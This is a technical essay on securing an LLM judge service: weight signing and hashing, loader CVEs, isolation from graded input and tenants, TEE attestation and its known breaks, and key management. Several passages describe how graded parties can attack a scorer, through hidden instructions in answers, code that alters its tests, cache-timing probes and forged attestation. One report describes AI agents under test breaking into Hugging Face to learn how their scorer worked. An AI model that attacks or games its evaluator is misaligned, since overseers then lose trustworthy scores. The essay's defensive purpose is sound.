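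To close the gap on disk, the program that loads the weights should hash the same bytes it loads. The model server has to read all 140 GB anyway, so hashing them on the way into memory would add little work, as with hashing during the download. It should not hash the file and then reopen it to load the weights, because someone could swap the file in between. Sigstore's add-on has a prototype mode that rechecks the files while the model runs. This limits how long tampering can go unnoticed, but the judge may issue false verdicts before a recheck detects it.

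If the model server crashes, Kubernetes can restart its container without rerunning the storage initializer, which skips the signature check. The new server then loads whatever is on the volume, so an attacker who can alter those files and crash the server can get a modified model loaded unchecked. The operator can prevent this by making the check part of the model server's own startup, or by replacing the whole pod after a crash, which repeats the download and the check.

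Some operators will want to record that a model has passed so they don't have to hash it again. Kliukovkin's rule is to index that result by the digest of the contents, never by their address, because the contents at an address can change. The stored result still only describes the bytes at the time of the check. The fast starts from a cached image have the same weakness. The test disk would need about 18 minutes to read 140 GB, so a pod that was ready in 12 seconds can't have hashed its cached copy again.

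Rollback is possible because withdrawn releases keep their valid signatures. A graded party who gains access to the model store could restore a version of the example judge with a known flaw, and a check that verifies only who signed the files would accept it. The attacker could also substitute a different model by the same developer. Kliukovkin's policy would therefore check the model's name and, where available, its version, but it does not specify how to require a recent release.

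The operator can close this route by pinning the intended release's root digest in the specification, so that the judge starts only if the files match. Someone then has to change the pin for every new release, and an operator who neglects this will keep running the flawed version. If the publisher updates the files at a Hugging Face address in place, the judge will also fail to start after each update. This is inconvenient, but it seems an advantage for a judge, since a new model should not begin grading before someone has approved it.

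A pinned digest protects the judge only from people who can't change the pin. Kliukovkin assumes that the specification and the cluster's rules are trustworthy, because anyone who can rewrite them can name a different judge and pin its digest.

The judge must also refuse to start when the check fails. Kliukovkin's "enforce" mode stops the pod if the digest or signature is wrong, the signature file is missing, or the verifier crashes or can't reach the source of its trusted keys. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the model store could bypass the check by deleting the signature. A "warn" mode, meant for a short transition period, reports the problem but starts the judge anyway. Kliukovkin stresses that this mode does not protect integrity. Teams that share a cluster should need cluster-wide permission to change their own mode.

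If the judge can't start with a model that fails the signature check, anyone who can damage the stored files can keep it from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, which seems right for most judge services because grading can usually wait. An outage does more harm when the judge supplies rewards during training, since the training run may have to stop too.

### Hashing the weights in GPU memory

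A hash taken in the computer's main memory can't detect changes made to the weights as they are copied from there to the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUDirect can bypass main memory and move files from storage straight into GPU memory, where an ordinary hashing program can't read them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a program that hashes the weights on the GPU itself.

Standard SHA-256 processes data in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. This leaves most of a GPU idle, since a GPU is fast only when thousands of threads work at once. Sentry therefore cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and has each thread hash one block. Threads then hash the digests together in pairs, and repeat this with the results until one digest remains, forming a Merkle tree. Sentry compares the final digest with the one the developer signed, and verifies the signature on the GPU too.

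The layers of a model are usually scattered across GPU memory. Sentry can copy them into one continuous area before hashing, but that takes as much extra memory as the model itself, another 140 GB for the example judge. Hashing them in place was faster in most tests and needed only 54 MB extra for an 8.6 GB model. A third version produces a digest for every layer, which helps an auditor confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

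Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which adds up the blocks' digests instead of pairing them. The total is Σ h(i, M_i), where M_i is block i and h is the hash function. Each 16-bit part of the digest is added separately, and any overflow is dropped. Including the block number i stops an attacker from reordering blocks. When one layer changes, the program can update the total quickly by subtracting the old digests and adding the new ones. The tree still seems safer for a judge, because such sums need long digests to resist forgery and Sentry's are only 64 bytes.

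Hashing in place with a tree on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The largest speedup was for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. With SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, the speedup was at most about 30 times on that card and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL on a CPU takes up to 26 seconds.

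Part of this gain comes from comparing against a CPU version that hashed the model sequentially on a 64-core machine. A parallel version would have narrowed the difference. GPT2-XL is also only about one-sixteenth the size of the example judge, which needs several GPUs at 16-bit precision. Sentry supports only NVIDIA hardware so far, though four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical digests.

To use Sentry, a judge developer would need to sign two sets of digests, because Sentry's digest covers the numbers in memory and won't match the file digests in an OMS manifest. Many inference engines split or rearrange weights as they load them, which would change Sentry's digest unless the check ran first. The tokenizer, chat template and rubric would still need their own check. Sentry's signing procedure copies the developer's private key into GPU memory, which is hard to reconcile with keeping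 that key inside a hardware device. The developer could avoid this by computing the digest on the GPU and signing it elsewhere.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs pursue the same idea in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). They implemented SHA-256 and SHA-384 in SYCL, a framework for programming GPUs from several manufacturers, and optimized the code for Intel GPUs. A model too large for one GPU would pass through it in portions, or several GPUs would each hash a share and combine the results in one tree. They claim that this cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds.

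They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, a figure that can apply only to weights already in GPU memory. Moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 GB per second they quote for the connection between main memory and GPU. Transferring the example judge over one such connection would alone take more than four seconds.

An operator should treat their sample code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as a sketch, because it reproduces the gap they set out to close. As printed, it reads and hashes the model file, then opens it again to load the weights into main memory. It also reports success without comparing the hash to anything, unless the caller supplies the signers' keys.

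The proposals differ most in what they ask the operator to trust.

| Check | What the attacker may control | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| KServe's storage initializer (proposed) | Model store and network | Specification, machine, and every container in the pod |
| Sentry | Model store, network and the operator's disk | The system running the check, and the authorities that vouch for signers' keys |
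| Spoczynski and Melara | The above, plus the host's operating system and hypervisor | The processor, the GPU and a protected connection between them |

The strongest protection in the table was not available when Spoczynski and Melara wrote. They list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities that depend on TDX Connect, Intel's extension of its TEE to attached devices such as GPUs. Without it, their method speeds up hashing, but the operator still has to trust the machine. In KServe and Sentry the operator also runs the check, so a passing result gives no assurance to a reader who distrusts the operator.

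### Files that exploit the loader

A model file in an unsafe format can take over the program that opens it, whatever weights it contains. Pickle files carry this risk because their instructions for rebuilding Python objects can call other functions. Storing weights doesn't require function calls, so a judge service should accept only formats like safetensors, which contain just the weights and a description of them.

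A safe weight format does not protect against every loader. Some models come with their own Python code, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has a setting that controls whether such code may run. CVE-2026-4372, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes a flaw in Transformers that let code run even though the user had disabled remote code. This is serious for a judge because code inside the model server can write any score. The operator should install a corrected release and stop relying on that setting as the only barrier. The operator should also load the judge from a local copy after checking every file against the manifest, so that an outsider can't add or alter a file unnoticed.

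CVE-2026-7482 affects the loader in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. A malformed model file could make the loader leak memory contents. Such leaks typically occur when a program uses a size or position written in the file without checking it and reads past the end of the real data. In a judge service, the exposed memory might hold the rubric, other people's answers or access credentials. The loader's maintainers have to fix such a flaw by checking every stated size against the actual file, and operators have to install the update. Operators should also prevent graded parties from submitting model files to the loader, since the judge needs only their answers.

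A signature check protects the loader only if it finishes before the loader opens any file. The storage initializer can ensure this by withholding the whole model until every digest matches. Hashing the weights in GPU memory is too late to protect the loader, which has already parsed the file. If tampering on the service's own machines is also a concern, the service needs one check before parsing and another on the loaded weights.

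An attacker can also try to change the loader's code while leaving every model file intact. Spolti reports that KServe 0.18 blocks specifications that set PYTHONPATH, which determines where Python looks for code. Someone who controlled this setting could make the model server run a different library. If someone instead altered the loader inside its container image, the image would no longer match the operator's manifest.

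Pinning that image also keeps its flaws in place. Fixing the loader changes the judge configuration, so the operator will have to benchmark the judge again and sign a new manifest. It would be sensible to have a quick procedure for this before the next loader flaw appears.

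## Isolating the judge from graded text, other tenants and the host

A judge that passed every check at loading can still return false scores if someone takes control of it while it runs. An attacker could do this through the material the judge grades, another customer's workload on the same hardware, or the host. The judge needs to be isolated from all three, and isolating it from one does little to protect it from the others. For example, encrypting the judge's memory against the host doesn't protect it from a malicious file submitted for grading.

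### Graded text and submitted code

The independent evaluation group METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how their automated scorer worked. Operators should therefore expect that a graded system may target its scorer.

Isolation limits what a judge can do if instructions hidden in an answer mislead it, although it can't stop the judge from being misled. A judge only has to read an answer and return a score, so it doesn't need web access, tools or permission to change files. Without them, the most a misled judge can do is return a wrong score in that grading.

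A malicious file can do more damage if it exploits a flaw in the software that opens it. CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in the widely used inference engine vLLM, let anyone run commands on a server by sending it a link to a malicious video, according to *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities. The attack combined an error message that revealed a memory address with a memory bug in the video decoder. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and affected versions from 0.8.3 until it was fixed in 0.14.1.

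Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates a flaw in vLLM as critical because an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. A default vLLM server required no login, and setting an API key didn't help because one route processed submitted videos before checking the key. The flaw affected only servers running a video model, which could include a judge that grades generated videos but not one that grades text.

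The repair was also incomplete. vLLM's developers had removed memory addresses from the error messages in one part of the program, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) lists five other places that still returned them, including one in code the developers added six days after the repair. The entry covers versions up to 0.23.0 and rates the remaining flaw's severity at only 5.3, since a leaked address doesn't run code. But the leak reduces the possible memory layouts from about four billion to about eight, which would make the next memory bug much easier to exploit.

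An operator can limit the harm from this kind of flaw before anyone fixes it. If the gateway replaces the engine's error messages with a generic one, the graded party never sees the address. If the judge grades only text, the gateway can reject images and video. The operator can also block outbound connections from the engine, which doesn't need the internet to grade because the storage initializer has already downloaded the weights. This would have stopped vLLM from fetching the malicious video. It might not help a service that accepts video inside the request, but it still makes it harder for a compromised engine to send out the rubric or other people's answers.

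The program that extracts text from submitted files needs its own isolation. It's probably more exposed than the engine, because formats such as PDF are far more complicated than plain text. It should process each submission in a separate environment that holds no keys and that the operator destroys afterwards.

Judges of programming tasks often run the submitted code and read the test results. This code should run in a separate virtual machine with limits on time and memory, never in the judge's container. A program that runs in the same process as its tests can alter them or report a false pass, so it is safer for a test program outside the virtual machine to send the inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. If the operator includes those outputs in the judge's prompt, they are still untrusted text, because the submitted program can print instructions to the judge.

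The engine should have read-only access to the rubric and no access to the signing key or stored verdicts. A separate program should assemble and sign each verdict record, taking the input digest from the gateway, the judge and configuration digests from the operator's manifest, and only the raw output and score from the engine. If the program copied every field from the engine, a compromised engine could get an entirely false record signed. With the fields drawn from separate sources, a compromised engine can still falsify scores, but it can't attach them to a different answer or name a different judge.

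One malicious answer could also affect everyone whose work the judge grades afterwards, because the engine keeps running between requests. Restarting it from a clean image at fixed intervals limits the damage. If the example judge graded 10,000 answers a day and restarted every night, a single compromise would affect at most 10,000 verdicts, though the attacker could try again the next day.

### Tenants sharing an engine or GPU

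Operators share hardware between customers, or tenants, to save money. The 4-bit version of the example judge leaves more than half of a 94 GB card free for another tenant's workload. Several tenants may also send their answers to the same engine, which is riskier because all their text passes through one program and the operating system can't keep it apart. A flaw in the engine, such as one of the ShadowMQ flaws in how engines pass messages between processes, could expose every tenant at once.

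Even a bug-free engine can leak information through its cache. As a model reads a prompt, the engine stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word). Many engines reuse these results when a later prompt begins with the same text, which suits a judge well because every request starts with the same rubric. But a cached prompt takes less time to process, and the sender can measure the difference.

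For the example judge, caching could make a large difference to response time. Reading one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 140 trillion operations. GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations per second would need 0.35 seconds, but the engine skips nearly all of this work if the answer is cached. A graded party who suspects that a competitor submitted a particular text could submit the same text and check whether the score comes back unusually quickly.

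This method confirms guesses but can't easily reveal an unknown essay, because the engine recomputes everything after the first difference. It is more realistic against a standard form with one or two unknown fields, such as a bid with a price. The rubric is harder to guess if the gateway always inserts it before the answer, because the graded party then can't test other versions of it, although a tenant who sends complete prompts to the same engine still can.

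The operator can close this leak by including the tenant's identity in the cache lookup, so that each tenant reuses only its own entries. This takes more memory. In a common design for a model of this size, each of 80 layers stores two sets of eight vectors per token, and each vector contains 128 two-byte numbers. That is 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 655 MB for a 2,000-token rubric. Twenty tenants with separate copies would use about 13 GB.

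The operator can test the separation by submitting a random text as one tenant, then submitting either the same text or a new one as another tenant, and comparing the response times. If σ is the typical variation in response time and δ is the time that a cache hit saves, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2(1.645 + 1.645)² σ²/δ² ≈ 21.6 σ²/δ²

for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real leak. With a variation of 100 milliseconds, about two requests per group would reveal a cached 1,000-token answer. Detecting a shared block of only 16 tokens, which saves about 5.6 milliseconds, would take about 6,900. An attacker can't repeat the measurement so freely, because the first attempt puts the guessed text in the cache and every later attempt is fast.

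Data can also leak between tenants through memory that a program has released but not erased. If the GPU driver gives this memory to another tenant's program without clearing it, that program may read old answers. When several tenants share one engine, clearing by the driver doesn't prevent leaks between them, because the engine keeps the memory and reuses it for the next request. A bug that reads past the end of one request's data could then return part of someone else's. The operator can search for such leaks by placing a random marker in one tenant's answers and looking for it in other tenants' outputs and in newly allocated GPU memory. Finding the marker proves a leak, though the search can easily miss one.

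Some data-centre GPUs can divide their memory and processors into hardware partitions. This separates tenants better than letting them take turns on the whole GPU, although they still share a driver and a physical card. Giving each tenant a separate engine removes the shared cache and process, but each additional copy of the example judge needs 140 GB of GPU memory. Separate cache entries are probably enough for most judge services, but separate engines make sense when direct competitors submit confidential work.

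### Containers, virtual machines and confidential GPUs

An operator can isolate the judge in four main ways. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A user-space kernel such as gVisor sits between the container and the host and handles most of the container's operating-system requests itself. A micro virtual machine has its own kernel and only a few simulated devices, so it exposes less code to attack than a full virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine runs in a TEE, and a confidential GPU extends the TEE's protection to the graphics card.

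| Technique | What the judge shares with its neighbours | Main cost | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, GPU driver and container software | Very little | Kernel flaws and escapes through the container software |
| User-space kernel | GPU driver and a small part of the host kernel | Slower file and network access | Flaws in the user-space kernel or the driver |
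| Micro virtual machine | Hypervisor and physical hardware | Memory for a second kernel, and often a whole GPU | Hypervisor flaws |
| Confidential virtual machine and GPU | Physical hardware, which the host still schedules | Special hardware, encrypted transfers and more complicated operation | Firmware flaws, timing leaks and physical attacks |

Judges in ordinary containers have an extra weakness because they need special software to reach the GPU, usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit on NVIDIA hardware. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that let a container escape to the host. An escaped container could read or change every other tenant's judge on the machine. The flaw affected all versions up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. Wiz had earlier used similar flaws to reach customer data at Replicate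 and DigitalOcean, two services that host AI models.

A newer flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2026-24260, is another time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It could let an attacker run code, gain privileges and alter data, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 8.5 in *CVE-2026-24260* (1 July 2026). Neither source describes it as a container escape. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw, and Red Hat offers no workaround for older versions, so operators need to update.

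A user-space kernel reduces the risk from flaws in the host kernel, but a judge inside one still sends its GPU requests to the host's driver. A micro virtual machine can avoid sharing the driver if it has its own GPU, although some kinds of micro virtual machine don't support GPUs. For work that doesn't need a GPU, such as extracting text or running submitted code, a micro virtual machine seems the best choice because the operator can start one for each submission and then destroy it.

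Confidential GPUs add the most delay when the judge starts, because all the weights have to reach the GPU in encrypted form. If encryption slowed the transfer from 32 GB to 4 GB per second, loading the example judge would take 35 seconds instead of about four. A 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes, so the added delay per verdict should be much smaller, but operators should measure it on their own judge before committing to the hardware.

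For most judge services, a dedicated GPU and a virtual machine protect reasonably well against other tenants. Neither protects the judge from the host, which can read the memory of any ordinary virtual machine. Confidential hardware is worth the extra effort if the reader doesn't trust the host, or if the developer doesn't want the host to see the weights.

### Remote attestation step by step

TEEs on ordinary processors encrypt the computer's main memory, but a judge also keeps its weights and answers in GPU memory. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. The protection is useful to a reader only if they have evidence that the judge is running inside it, which remote attestation provides. IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* describes the attestation exchange on Intel processors. For a judge, the exchange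 would work as follows.

1. **Start-up measurement.** As the confidential virtual machine starts, trusted firmware hashes its initial contents. The result is the launch measurement.
2. **Nonce.** The checker sends a fresh one-time value.
3. **Report.** The virtual machine asks the processor for a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and settings such as whether debugging is on. The virtual machine can also include a digest of its own public key, to connect the report to an encrypted connection.
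4. **Hardware signature.** A protected program called the Quoting Enclave signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to the chip and to Intel.
5. **Certificate check.** The checker verifies the signature and follows the certificates to Intel's root certificate.
6. **Comparison.** The checker compares the measurement with an approved value. It rejects the machine if the values differ, the nonce is wrong, debugging is on or the firmware is too old.
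7. **Decision.** If everything matches, the checker sends the answers or releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

The launch measurement doesn't cover the example judge's 140 GB of weights because they load later, so software inside the virtual machine has to check them against the signed manifest. The software can then add the manifest's digest to a register that the report also contains. Each addition changes the register's value from r to r′ = H(r ‖ d), where d is the new digest, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function. Software can add more digests, but it can't remove or reorder earlier ones without changing the register's final value.

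The approved measurement has to come from someone who knows what software it represents. Ideally, the operator publishes the source code and build instructions, and someone independent builds the image and gets the same measurement. Otherwise, a match shows only that the machine is running the same unknown software as before.

The approved values must also include a minimum firmware version. In August, Intel (2026) announced high-severity flaws in its TDX firmware that could disclose information or give an attacker more privileges. A checker that accepts any genuine Intel signature would keep accepting machines with the old firmware. The GPU produces its own signed report, and the checker has to confirm that this report and the processor's come from the same machine.

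Even a perfect match shows only which software the machine started. A video judge running a version of vLLM vulnerable to CVE-2026-22778 would pass the check before and after an attacker took it over, because the measured software would still be the approved version.

### Trusting the chip vendor

Remote attestation moves the reader's trust from the host to the chip vendor. The reader must assume that the vendor gives each chip its own key, that nobody can copy the key, and that the firmware measures software correctly. A vendor that certified a key outside a genuine chip could make any software look like the approved judge. Outsiders can check little of this. In their study of confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point to proprietary components, undocumented functions and complicated exchanges between processor and GPU.

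*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers with physical access to a server can extract the signing keys, even from fully updated Intel machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated about $170,000. With an extracted key, an attacker can sign a report for any software on any computer, without a TEE. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA GPU report from another computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface to a language model outside any TEE, and it still passed NVIDIA's check. An operator could substitute a different judge in the same way.

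Intel repeated in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, the same position it had taken on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. For the same reason, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

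*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper attack that needed $159 in parts, not counting labour and development, and only brief physical access to the server. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false measurement, so a rogue judge could pass as the approved judge. In TDX's default memory-protection mode, they could also read another virtual machine's private memory. A stricter mode would prevent the memory reads but not the forgery.

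The researchers call DDRop the first attack of its kind to alter what a server reads from DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but again placed them outside their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist. It adds that a simple software patch isn't possible.

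Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. Fabricked let a malicious host read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports, and it worked every time. AMD treated Fabricked as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates for three generations of processors. A checker should therefore refuse AMD machines that lack the update.

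A host may also learn what a judge is reading without breaking the encryption. TDXRay, another attack from April 2026, traces which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses by observing timing and the processor's cache. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidelines. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as already known and out of scope, and recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. This may be difficult for a judge, because its tokenizer looks up different table entries for different text. The leak threatens the confidentiality of answers, but it doesn't let the host change a score.

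Attested TLS combines remote attestation with an encrypted connection, but a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine. The client checks the genuine server but encrypts its data for the malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. If a judge service had the same weakness, a client could send confidential answers to the wrong machine even after its attestation check succeeded.

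The physical attacks matter most for a judge when its operator owns the servers and has an interest in the scores. A laboratory that grades its own models on its own machines has both the access and the motive to forge a report, as does a developer who runs benchmarks inside a TEE on its own hardware. Intel and AMD exclude this kind of attacker from their threat models.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that checkers verify whether the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific chips known to be in one. With either measure, a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would no longer be enough to pass the check. But both require some of the trust in the host that a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. A sensible arrangement is to rent the hardware from a cloud provider with no stake in the results and accept reports only from its chips. The TEE then protects the judge mainly against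 remote intruders and administrators who can't open the server, if the firmware is current.

### Testable isolation requirements

An operator or outside auditor can test the following requirements on a running judge service.

1. **No outbound connections.** Submit an answer that contains a link to a server the tester controls. The engine must not contact it, and an attempt to connect from inside the engine's container must also fail.
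2. **No access to the rubric, keys or logs beyond what grading needs.** From the engine's account, try to change the rubric, read the signing key and edit a stored verdict. All three attempts must fail.
3. **A new environment for every submission.** Submit code that leaves a file behind. The next submission must not find it.
4. **Generic error messages.** Submit damaged files of every accepted type. The replies must not include memory addresses, file paths or the engine's own error text.
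5. **Separate caches.** Run the timing test with two tenants. Identical and new texts must take the same time, within a limit that the operator states in advance.
6. **No leftover text.** Put a random marker in one tenant's answers and search the other tenants' outputs and newly allocated GPU memory for it.
7. **Strict remote attestation.** If the service uses a TEE, present an old report, an unapproved measurement, a machine in debug mode, outdated firmware and a GPU report from another machine. The checker must reject each one.
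8. **Minimum software versions.** Start a test machine with an outdated container toolkit or GPU driver. The gateway must not send it any answers to grade.

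## Signing keys, decryption keys and key-management services

Keeping the signing key out of the engine's reach does not settle where to store it or who should control it. A judge service can have five kinds of secret to protect, and a thief gains something different from each.

| Key or credential | What needs to use it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-release key | The developer's release workflow, a few times a year | Sign an altered judge as the developer |
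| Weight-decryption key | The machine that loads the judge, at every start | Copy secret weights |
| Verdict-signing key | The program that assembles verdict records, for every verdict | Forge any verdict |
| Log-checkpoint key | The program that runs the verdict log, at regular intervals | Sign a false history of the log |
| Credentials for outside model providers | The gateway that forwards requests to them | Use the provider's models at the operator's expense |

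A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's size and contents at one moment. A judge with public weights doesn't need a decryption key, and a service needs provider credentials only if it sends some answers to another company's model.

Programs handle all the routine key uses in the table. Administrators need to create and replace keys and decide which programs may use each one. They don't need to sign or decrypt anything themselves, and an administrator who can sign could forge a verdict without breaking into any system.

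No role should hold two of these keys, because detecting the theft of one often depends on another being secure. Suppose a thief has only the verdict-signing key and forges a score of 9 for an answer that deserves a 4. The record identifies the genuine judge, so an auditor who runs that judge on the same answer will get about 4 and notice the difference. A thief who also has the model-release key can sign a doctored judge that gives the answer a 9. The audit will then miss the forgery unless the auditor knows which root digest the developer meant to release.

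The verdict-signing and log-checkpoint keys are just as dangerous together. A thief with the verdict-signing key can forge a verdict dated last month, but it will be missing from last month's log. If the thief also has the log-checkpoint key, they can sign a different log that contains it. Someone with the model-release and weight-decryption keys can decrypt secret weights, alter them and publish them under the developer's name. The gateway accepts requests from outside and is probably the easiest part to break into, so it should hold only the provider credentials.

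A small operator may not have enough staff to give every key its own administrator. If the developer is a separate company, it already holds the release key. The operator's next priority should probably be having an outsider run the log.

### One signing call

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them internally. If the owner configures it properly, it never outputs a private key. A key-management service (KMS) puts access rules and a log in front of such devices so that many programs can share them. Suppose the example judge has just graded an answer and the signing program has assembled a 600-byte verdict record.

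1. **Request.** The program hashes the record and sends the KMS the 32-byte digest and the name of the key. The KMS never receives the answer or the score.
2. **Authentication.** The KMS checks who is calling. The program should prove its identity with a short-lived credential from the cloud platform, because a password in a settings file would be one more secret to steal.
3. **Authorization.** The KMS looks up whether this caller may sign with this key. The policy should let the program sign and do nothing else, so that it can't delete the key or change the policy.
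4. **Signing.** The HSM signs the digest inside its own boundary, and the KMS returns the signature, which takes up 64 bytes with a common method.
5. **Recording.** The KMS logs the time, the caller, the key and the result. It should log refused requests too.

Keeping the signing key in a key-management service (KMS) stops an intruder from copying the key, but not from using it. An intruder who controls the signing program can have false records signed until someone notices, because the KMS can't verify from a digest whether the score behind it is true. The forging stops once the operator shuts the intruder out, whereas a copied key keeps working until every verifier rejects it.

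The operator can also use the KMS log to look for forgeries. If the service stored 10,000 verdicts in a day and the KMS logged 10,040 signatures, the operator has 40 signatures to explain. Some will be harmless retries. To help identify them, the signing program should keep the digest from every request, since the KMS log may not contain it. A record with a valid signature but no matching KMS call is more alarming, because it suggests that someone has copied the key and is signing elsewhere.

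### Encrypting 140 GB with a 32-byte key

A KMS handles small messages. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes per encryption request, so encrypting the example judge directly would take about 34 million requests. Envelope encryption takes one request to encrypt the weights and one each time the judge starts.

1. The developer's program asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS returns a random 32-byte key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under a master key that stays in the HSM.
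2. The program encrypts the 140 GB itself with the readable data key, then erases that key from memory.
3. The program stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights. Someone who copies both still can't read the weights.
4. When the judge starts, its machine sends the encrypted data key to the KMS. If the policy allows it, the KMS decrypts the data key and returns it, and the machine decrypts the weights.

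The usual encryption method, AES-GCM, can't process more than about 69 GB as a single message, so the program has to split the weights into pieces. At 1 MB each, there would be 140,000 pieces. Each has a 16-byte tag that lets the program detect any change, and the tags would total about 2.2 MB. Every piece needs a different one-time number, because repeating one under the same key weakens both the secrecy and the tags. The program should also include each piece's position when it computes the tag, so that an attacker can't rearrange the pieces without being detected.

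The tags don't replace the developer's signature, because anyone with the data key can alter the weights and compute new tags. Every machine that has loaded the judge has had that key. The machine should therefore check the decrypted files against the signed manifest before the loader opens them.

With envelope encryption, the developer can replace the master key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key. If the data key itself has leaked, replacing the master key doesn't help, and the developer has to encrypt all 140 GB of weights again under a new key. A thief who kept the old files can still read them, so leaked weights can't be taken back in the way that an operator can withdraw forged verdicts.

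### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

Under an ordinary policy, the KMS checks the machine's credentials before it returns the data key, but someone with control of the host could copy those credentials. Conditional key release also requires remote attestation, so the KMS releases the key only to approved software in a protected environment.

In AWS, that environment can be a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine with no storage or network connection. The enclave sends the KMS the encrypted data key and a signed document containing its measurements and a public key. If the measurements match those in the key's policy, the KMS decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it with the enclave's public key. The surrounding machine passes on the reply but can't read it. An enclave has no GPU, so the example judge couldn't run in one, but AWS has since extended the check to whole virtual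 machines. The check doesn't protect against AWS itself, because AWS signs the document.

Microsoft calls Azure's version Secure Key Release. The owner marks a key as exportable and attaches a release policy. A confidential virtual machine sends its evidence to a separate Azure service, which checks it and returns a signed token. The machine then presents the token to the key vault. If the token satisfies the policy, the vault encrypts the key for that machine and releases it. If the released key is the master key, a leak from one approved machine exposes every judge whose data key the developer encrypted with it.

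Trustee, from the open-source Confidential Containers project, is a key broker that a developer can run on its own premises. It checks evidence from TEEs from several vendors against a policy the developer writes. Trustee seems the best choice when another company operates the judge, because neither that company nor its cloud provider decides who gets the weights.

An administrator who can edit the policy can defeat all three. The most direct way is to approve the measurement of a modified image that copies out the weights. The administrator could also remove the condition, decrypt the data key and put the condition back, after which the policy would look normal. Lowering the minimum firmware version would let in a machine with a known flaw. Deleting the key would prevent the judge from starting anywhere, although AWS imposes a waiting period of at least seven days.

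Azure lets an owner make a key's release policy immutable. The policy covers only key export, so the owner also has to deny administrators permission to decrypt with the key inside the vault. Every software update changes the judge's measurement, so if an immutable policy lists only one measurement, the owner needs a new key for each update. Envelope encryption makes this manageable because the developer re-encrypts only the data key. If the policy has to stay editable, two people should approve each change, and the record of changes should go to an account that neither of them controls.

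The policy also depends on authentic attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from genuine processors and used them to forge remote attestation reports. A KMS that accepted such a report would release the data key.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

CoSAI calls short-lived certificates an emerging standard and cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of what can happen when a long-lived key leaks. The example doesn't really fit, because the attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. A short-lived certificate would not have prevented this, since it would still have been valid when the company signed the software.

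If a thief copies a signing key, a short-lived certificate limits the damage because the copy becomes useless when the certificate expires. But a program that signs verdicts continuously needs a steady supply of certificates. If each lasted ten minutes, the example judge would use 144 a day, each covering about 69 of its 10,000 daily verdicts. If the identity provider or certificate authority went down for more than ten minutes, the service would have to stop issuing verdicts or hold them unsigned. A one-day certificate would outlast most outages, but a thief could use a copied key for up to a day. Signing with a long-lived key in a KMS depends only on the KMS being available.

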